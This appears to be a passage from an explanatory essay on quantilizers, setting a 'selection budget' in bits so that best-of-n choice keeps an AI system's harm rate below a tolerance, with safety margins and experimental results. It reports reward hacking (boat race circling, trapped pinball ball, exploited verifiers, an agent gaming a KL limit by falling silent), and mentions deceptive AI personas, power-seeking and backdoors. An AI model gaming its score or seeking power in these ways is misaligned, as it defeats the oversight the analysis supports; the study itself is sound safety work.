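Dividing the budget's ratio by ten lowers the budget by 3.32 bits. This margin covers every kind of situation that made up at least a tenth of the test, and any change in how often those kinds occur. Rarer situations need a larger margin. A market panic that made up 1% of the test could have up to 100 times the average harm rate, and the test sets no limit on the rate in a panic that never appeared in it. If the system can detect a panic, it can use less selection then and keep the larger budget the rest of the time.

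Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, try to predict which prompts are risky by estimating how many outputs a language model can produce for each one before the first unsafe output. Some prompts may need about 100 million draws before an unsafe output becomes likely, so they stop early on most prompts. They handle these unfinished counts as medical researchers handle patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They then use prompts kept back from training to adjust the predictions, so that the predicted number is too high no more than, for example, 10% of the time.

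This gives a limit for best-of-n. If the system draws fewer candidates than the number predicted for the prompt, it can return an unsafe output only when the prediction was too high. But the 10% is again an average over prompts like those in the data, not a guarantee for a particular prompt, and it is a thousand times the fund's tolerance.

### When the base distribution only imitates people

If the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people, the budget should be based on the model's own harm rate. That rate can be much higher than people's because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, an imitator in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to actions that people would never take, and an optimiser can seek out those actions.

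Training does little to prevent this, because it penalises a model mainly for giving too little probability to what people do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model takes it one time in a million. The usual measure of error, the KL divergence from people to the model, is then about a millionth of a bit. But 6.64 bits of selection can raise the action's probability to 1 in 10,000, and 20 bits can make it certain. Because people never take the action, the ratio of the selecting system's probability to theirs is infinite.

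Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation, which is 14.4 or 28.9 bits. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. Once both had fallen silent, the original model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence.

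GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behaviour was much further from humans' than from the model's. However, that figure is a guess about the training data, and the harm was only rudeness. In the 2025 version of the paper, they describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the full failure that their theory predicts.

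As a remedy, they propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible theories about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the true theory is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than it is among people. Applying b bits of selection to this imitator therefore makes harm at most 2^b times as likely as it is among people, even in new situations. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

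A LessWrong reader objected to Cohen and colleagues that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another comment suggested limiting departures from the base model in summaries of the text as well as word by word, since a strange conversation may look ordinary one word at a time. It also warned that strange outputs might have strange summaries to which the model still assigns high probability.

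Kalai and colleagues offer a more practical way to avoid trusting one model. In each round, their algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give this output, divides that by the average over all k models, and keeps the output with the resulting probability. If it keeps no output in R rounds, it abstains. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, so eight rounds count as 3 bits. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking these probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

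Using several models protects against an error only if enough of them don't share it. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in many models separately, while the same jailbreak often works on many models. Imitators trained on similar data may well share the errors that Cohen and colleagues describe.

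The trading fund doesn't need a separate margin for imitation error in the situations it tested, because it measured p in plans the model itself wrote. In other situations, it has no measured rate and no reason to trust the human rate.

### When the whole argument may be wrong

Every margin so far assumes that the rest of the reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. The full probability is

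P(harm) = P(harm, if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

For a selection budget, let f be the probability that the argument is flawed and the decision does harm as a result. The total probability of harm is then at most f + 2^b · p, so the budget becomes

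b ≤ log₂((τ − f)/p)

If f is at least τ, no selection is allowed, however low p is. If f is a fifth of τ, it reduces the allowed selection by only 0.32 bits.

The flaw could lie in the theory, for example if other traders copy the fund's plans. It could also lie in the model of the situation, if the test left out a kind of market, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues mention a Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. An operator who read a budget of 6.64 bits as 6.64 nats would multiply harm by up to 768 instead of 100.

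Ord and colleagues think flaws are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and hospital studies suggesting dose errors in 1–2% of cases. A safety analysis for a particle collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10^-9 a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Two researchers found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected it, and the estimated risk remained very low. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, also observes that expensive analyses of very unlikely accidents often turn out to be wrong, and does not attribute this to wickedness.

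These error rates come from medicine and academic publishing, so they are rough guides at best to an argument about an AI system. Still, they make it hard to believe that any such argument has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Because the fund tolerates only a 10^-4 chance of harm, it also needs a reason to think that most flaws would not lead to harm.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses a similar formula for new aircraft and other critical systems. If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10^9 uses, and sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000, the probability of failure on the next use is at most about 10^-5. Almost all of this bound comes from the 1% doubt, so proving an even lower failure rate would hardly reduce it. In a selection budget, by contrast, a tenfold lower p still adds 3.32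 bits while f is below τ.

Accident-free use slowly reduces the doubt. In another of their examples, an assessor begins 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 10^-5. The system has to complete 1,000 uses without an accident before the bound on the probability of an accident in the next use falls to 10^-4. The trading fund could begin with little selection and increase it as its record grows. But an accident-free record at 1 bit would be weak evidence about what happens at 5 bits, where the system chooses more extreme plans.

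A second, independent argument also reduces f. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts could not agree that the software protecting the reactor would fail less than 1 time in 10,000. According to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system also protected the reactor. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 claim.

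### The fund's budget, step by step

The fund starts with its tolerance of 10^-4 and the asserted rate of 10^-6. It replaces that rate with the 95% limit from a million clean plans, then multiplies the limit by ten because turbulent markets made up a tenth of the test and could contain all the harm.

Finally, it reduces τ by 2 × 10^-5 for the chance that the argument fails, treating every failure as harmful. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would give the same figure if a failed argument led to harm in 2% of decisions.

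| Step | p | τ | Budget in bits | Smallest fraction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted rate | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 6.64 | top 1% |
| Limit from a million clean plans | 3 × 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 5.06 | top 3% |
| Tenfold allowance for turbulent markets | 3 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 | 1.74 | top 30% |
| Chance that the argument fails | 3 × 10^-5 | 8 × 10^-5 | 1.41 | top 37.5% |

The fund can let selection make harm at most 8/3 times as likely. It can stay within this limit by having the model write eight plans and picking at random among the three most profitable. The chosen plan then does harm with a probability of at most 8 × 10^-5, and adding the chance that the argument fails brings the total to at most 10^-4.

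The margins reduce the permitted ratio from 100 to 2.67. The allowance for turbulent markets accounts for 3.32 of the 5.23 bits lost, so the fund would gain most by testing more plans in those markets. If it had a million clean plans for turbulent markets and at least as many for calm ones, it could drop the tenfold allowance and use 4.74 bits of selection.

The calculation assumes that no crash requires several plans together and that the fund has counted every step of selection. The second assumption matters because a manager's later choice among four such plans would by itself exceed the budget.

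### Margins that cover the same error twice

A cautious operator may subtract several margins for the same source of error. The fund tested 100,000 plans for turbulent markets and found none harmful, so the 95% limit for those markets is 3/100,000, or 3 × 10^-5, the same figure that the tenfold allowance produced. An operator who calculated the limit from the turbulent plans alone and then multiplied it by ten would needlessly lose 3.32 bits of selection. Applying another factor of ten in case turbulent markets became more common would also be unnecessary, because a limit that holds within those markets doesn't depend on how often they occur.

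Multiplying upper limits also exaggerates the risk. Suppose a harm requires three independent failures, and tests that found no failures give each failure rate an upper limit three times its mean. The product of the limits is 27 times the product of the means, which lowers the allowed selection by 4.75 bits, although all three rates are very unlikely to be at their limits at once. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining limits in this way makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. If the operator's uncertainties about the rates are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. An operator with defensible means can then multiply them and add one margin at the end.

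Separate limits for many situations have the opposite problem. If the fund calculated a 95% limit for each of 20 kinds of market, it should expect that one might be too low. To be 95% sure that all 20 are high enough, it has to use about 6/n for each kind instead of 3/n, which reduces the selection it can allow by one bit.

When a system makes many decisions, the operator can subtract the chance of a flawed argument just once from the total tolerance, because a single flaw would affect all the decisions together. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of any harm in a year of 100,000 decisions, or 10^-7 for each, and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Subtracting 10^-3 from each decision's 10^-7 would leave nothing, but subtracting it once from the yearly 1% leaves 0.9% to share among the decisions and lowers the selection allowed for each by 0.15 bits.

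That smaller deduction limits only the chance that any harm occurs in a year. If the argument is flawed, the system might do harm thousands of times before anyone stops it. An operator who also wants to limit the average number of harmful decisions has to multiply the chance of a flaw by the number of harms it could cause. If monitoring would stop the system after ten harmful decisions, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw adds as much as 0.01 a year to that average, which equals the entire yearly tolerance.

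## When the budget is too small to be useful

After its safety margins, the trading fund has 1.41 bits of selection left, so it can draw from its top 37.5% of plans. How much this improves its choices depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the average score of the top fraction q is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the lowest score in that fraction, in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

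| Bits of selection | Fraction kept | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Most that harm can be multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 50% | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1.41 | top 37.5% | 1.01 | 2.67 |
| 3.32 | top 10% | 1.75 | 10 |
| 6.64 | top 1% | 2.67 | 100 |
| 9.97 | top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 |

The first bit of selection raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations and the tenth by only 0.20, but each doubles the limit on how many times more likely selection can make harm. Going from 10 bits to 20 raises the average from 3.37 to 4.96 standard deviations and the limit from about 1,000 to about a million. A small budget therefore gives much of the available gain. Drawing from the top 10% gives about two-thirds of the improvement from drawing from the top 1%, and the limit is 10 instead of 100.

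These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. If high scores are more common, as in an exponential distribution, each additional bit of selection adds the same 0.69 standard deviations. The gain in score also overstates the gain in true value. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, true value rises by half as many standard deviations as the score.

Some tasks are either completed or not. Suppose a share s of ordinary plans completes the task, a share p does harm, and the score ranks the successful plans first. Drawing from the top fraction s then always succeeds, and the probability of harm is at most p/s. If 1% of plans succeed and one in a billion does harm, drawing from the top 1% takes 6.64 bits of selection and guarantees success, with a probability of harm of at most 10^-7. If only one plan in 100 million succeeds, the probability of harm could be as high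 as 10% at the same base rate.

### Does selection add power only by adding danger?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) doubts that top-q selection adds much to the model that supplies the candidates. Jermyn imagines asking a language model trained on human writing how a good person would accomplish some task. A single answer is about as capable as a random good person's. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution.

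Drawing many answers and keeping the best makes improbable answers more likely. The model might portray a biologist so capable that they are unlikely to exist, instead of an extremely capable one who could well be alive today. It might also portray the more plausible biologist on an exceptionally good day, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that selection makes the system more dangerous to the extent that it makes the system more powerful. Selection also takes a lot of compute, since each further bit doubles the number of draws. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer.

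One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than non-generative models, not to improve the safety of generative models such as Jermyn's language model. They can be safer when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter was more worried that the training distribution would be unsafe. They also suggested reducing the computation by training a second model on the filtered answers, though that model would only approximate the selected distribution.

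The guarantee on average cost needs only a finite average under the base distribution, and the guarantee on the probability of harm doesn't depend on the size of the cost. Another comment mistakenly claimed, and Jermyn agreed, that the guarantee fails unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. In practice, though, a few enormous costs can make the average impossible to estimate.

Jermyn is right that the limit on harm rises with every bit of selection. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that no other rule avoids this trade-off without some knowledge of the harm. But multiplying the probabilities of success and harm by the same factor can affect them very differently. In the example where 1% of plans succeed, a hundredfold increase makes success certain and leaves harm very rare. Jermyn's objection is strongest for tasks like the quantum chemistry problem, where ordinary people almost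 never succeed.

The objection is even stronger if successful plans are often harmful. In *The murderous shortcut*, Thomas Kwa (2024) considers a task, such as curing cancer, where most plans that meet the specification are unsafe. Kwa attributes this to *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power. If 60% of successful plans are harmful, p is at least 0.6 · s, so drawing only successful plans can't guarantee a probability of harm below 60%.

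For other tasks, a modest improvement is enough. In the boat race where a program circled to collect points, circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues infer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that a quantilizer would probably have to give up only about 20% of the score to choose among many winning policies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result it calls Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information, but an agent with limited enough capabilities can still beat ordinary performance. The theorem shows that a suitable goal exists for the limited agent but doesn't guarantee that a given score will work.

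### A perfect optimiser that sends short messages

According to another forum argument, a quantilizer works like a perfect optimiser with limited output. Drawing from the top 2^-n of strategies performs as well as choosing the best strategy that n bits can describe, apart from a fixed number of extra bits.

Suppose the base distribution gives any strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least about 2^-n, as random computer programs would. The best n-bit strategy is then probable enough to fill the top 2^-n of the distribution, so a quantilizer drawing from that fraction does at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, in a long list of random draws from the base distribution, about one draw in 2^n is in the top 2^-n. One such draw usually appears within the first few multiples of 2^n places, so an optimiser can specify its position in the list with about n bits.

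The danger of a short message from an AI depends on what the message can select. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick make coffee half the time. An optimiser that can send only two bits, to choose among four fresh imitations of human attempts, can get coffee 94% of the time. Even if it is hostile, it can make any harm at most four times as likely. This weakens the critic's argument that quantilizers are a failure because safety researchers had already found limits on an AI's inputs and outputs unsatisfactory.

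Two bits of selection would achieve almost nothing if the robot's base distribution were random motor commands, since nearly all of those would leave it twitching on the floor. If the base distribution were random programs, the shortest harmful program would also limit the budget. If that program is ℓ bits long, its probability is about 2^-ℓ, so the budget is at most about ℓ − log₂(1/τ) bits. At a tolerance τ of one in a million, a useful program would have to be about 20 bits shorter than the shortest harmful one. Designers can't count on that, so a quantilizer needs a base distribution that already favours ordinary, competent behaviour.

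### What happened in experiments

Carey's 2019 experiments compared top-q selection with maximisation and plain imitation in three simulated tasks. In each task, the system ranked behaviour by an imperfect score while Carey separately measured true performance.

| Task | Score | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | how far right the car is | speed in reaching the finish | 901 |
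| Make a simulated robot hop | how far it leans forward | time and distance covered | 3,835 |
| Play video pinball | points | points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

The maximisers earned high scores but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best-scoring half, quarter, tenth and hundredth of the demonstrations, and the networks outperformed the maximisers in all three tasks.

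Plain imitation was harder to beat, even in pinball. Pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden penalty could never become a benefit. Having little data may partly explain the difficulty in pinball, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on simulated robots that had to handle objects without breaking safety rules. A program called a verifier predicted the result of each short movement and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: errors in object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times under each condition.

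| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Best-of-75 uses 6.23 bits per decision, but the robot chose again every five control steps, up to 40 times in a run, so a run could use up to 249 bits. That is far too many for a useful worst-case guarantee. In practice, selection with faulty verifiers helped slightly on average but did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group, the tasks involved people and the arm responded too strongly in the verifier's simulation. Going from 30 to 75 candidates in that group lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, so it isn't typical.

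Softer selection, which chooses randomly among the 75 candidates but favors higher scores, worked better than always taking the top score when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Khattar and colleagues found no single degree of softness that was best for every fault.

Performance can rise and then fall as selection increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which best-of-n first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68. With more candidates, the average falls toward 0.10 because selection concentrates on a rare, bad output with the highest score. With a different faulty score, performance gets worse from the start.

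Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give an algorithm that finds the best stopping point from data on scores and true rewards. Their claim that the average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, for any bounded true reward, is too general. Suppose only the outputs between the 60th and 80th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.1% are good. The chance of selecting a good output is then 20% with one candidate, 30% with three, 3% with 30 and almost 100% with 10,000. If those same outputs are harmful instead of good, the harm seems to have disappeared at 30 candidates but is nearly certain at 10,000.

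### Choosing the fraction without a fixed tolerance

An operator who can measure harm in the same units as the score can weigh the two to choose q. If hidden effects are never beneficial and reduce performance by L on average in a random draw, Carey's guarantee is that true performance is at least the average score minus L/q. The operator picks the q that maximizes this lower bound.

Suppose the fund's profit forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million, and a random plan has an average hidden cost of $10,000. The table shows gains relative to the average forecast.

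| Fraction kept | Gain in forecast profit | Highest average hidden cost | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | $0 | $0.01 million | −$0.01 million |
| top 10% | $1.75 million | $0.10 million | $1.65 million |
| top 2.6% | $2.32 million | $0.38 million | $1.94 million |
| top 1% | $2.67 million | $1.00 million | $1.67 million |
| top 0.1% | $3.37 million | $10.00 million | −$6.63 million |

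The best choice is the top 2.6%, or 5.27 bits. The lowest forecast in that fraction is $1.94 million above average, the same as the guaranteed gain, so including any plan with a lower forecast would reduce the guarantee. If the average hidden cost were $100,000, the best choice would be the top 18%, or about 2.4 bits.

This rule may allow more risk than the people exposed to it would accept. If the $10,000 average comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 billion crash, drawing from the top 2.6% could cause a crash about once in 2,600 decisions. A tolerance of 10^-4 would require the fund to draw from at least its top 10%, which lowers the guaranteed gain by a little under $300,000. An operator can calculate the fraction under both rules and use the larger one.

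Everitt and colleagues derive a fraction from the share of situations in which the score is false. In their model, an agent learns the apparent reward, from 0 to 1, of every state it can reach. In a share x of states, the apparent reward is false and the true reward may be zero. The agent picks at random among states with an apparent reward of at least δ and stays in the one it picks.

If at least a share 1 − δ of states qualify, the chance of picking a false one is at most x/(1 − δ). The average true reward is then at least

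δ · (1 − x/(1 − δ))

which is largest when δ = 1 − √x. If 0.1% of states are false, the agent draws from at least the top 3.2% and picks a false state at most 3.2% of the time. Its average true reward is at least 0.94. A maximiser could get almost nothing, because a false state may appear to be the best.

One test used a grid of 25 squares, one of which falsely showed the maximum reward. The formula sets δ at 0.8. With four good squares, a standard learning program earned an average true reward of 0.009 and the quantilizer earned 0.765. With only one good square, the quantilizer earned 0.049, because the formula assumes that at least a fifth of squares have high rewards. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised the result to 0.378. The rule's performance therefore depends on how common both good and false options are.

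A proposal called *soft optimisation* uses the score's measured reliability to set the limit on selection. Developers compare the score with people's judgements on ordinary plans held back from training, and calculate an upper bound on its average error. Selecting the top fraction q can multiply that average error by at most 1/q. The system then considers every goal that could be the true one, given this larger error, and chooses the selection rule with the best worst-case result.

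For example, if the average absolute error is at most 0.01, it can still reach 0.1 among the top 10%, so a top tenth with an average score of 0.8 has an average true value of at least 0.7. With this measure of error, top-q selection is always the best rule. With a measure based on the probability that the system gives to the true value, the best rule sometimes also leaves out the highest scores when they are too uncertain.

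This method replaces a guess about hidden harm with a measurement, but it misses any harm that people overlook in the test plans. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) takes a related approach to training, using a rule to stop optimising an unreliable reward before true performance can fall.

### When the task needs more bits

An operator can enlarge the budget by finding a base distribution that does harm less often. Each tenfold fall in p adds 3.32 bits. Imitating careful experts instead of people in general might lower p, but the operator has to measure the new rate. Designers can also make safe success more common, so that the task needs fewer bits. For example, a robot that has to make a paperclip from raw steel may need a rare and ingenious plan, but giving it suitable tools could let many ordinary plans succeed.

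A better score makes each bit more useful, though it doesn't enlarge the worst-case budget. If the correlation between score and true value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, drawing from the top 10% improves true value by 1.40 standard deviations instead of 0.88. Getting the same gain with the worse score would take about 7.3 bits and could make harm up to about 150 times as likely, instead of 10 times.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) improves the score by penalising answers that look unfamiliar. In tests with up to 512 candidates from a small language model, a fairly strong penalty reduced the damage from over-optimisation while keeping most of the benefit of extra candidates. Khattar and colleagues reweighted their verifier's safety and progress scores. In the group involving people, this raised safe completion with 75 candidates to 86%, but performance worsened across the tasks where the simulated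 arm responded too weakly. An operator therefore has to test a corrected score on the kinds of error it will face.

Evidence that harmful actions rank low can justify a larger budget for harms that people can recognise. Without such evidence, an operator may be tempted to allow one more bit, especially if nothing went wrong last time. If a task still needs more selection than the budget allows, the operator should not delegate the decision to the system. People can make the decision themselves, or leave the task undone if they can't tell its safe solutions from its harmful ones either.
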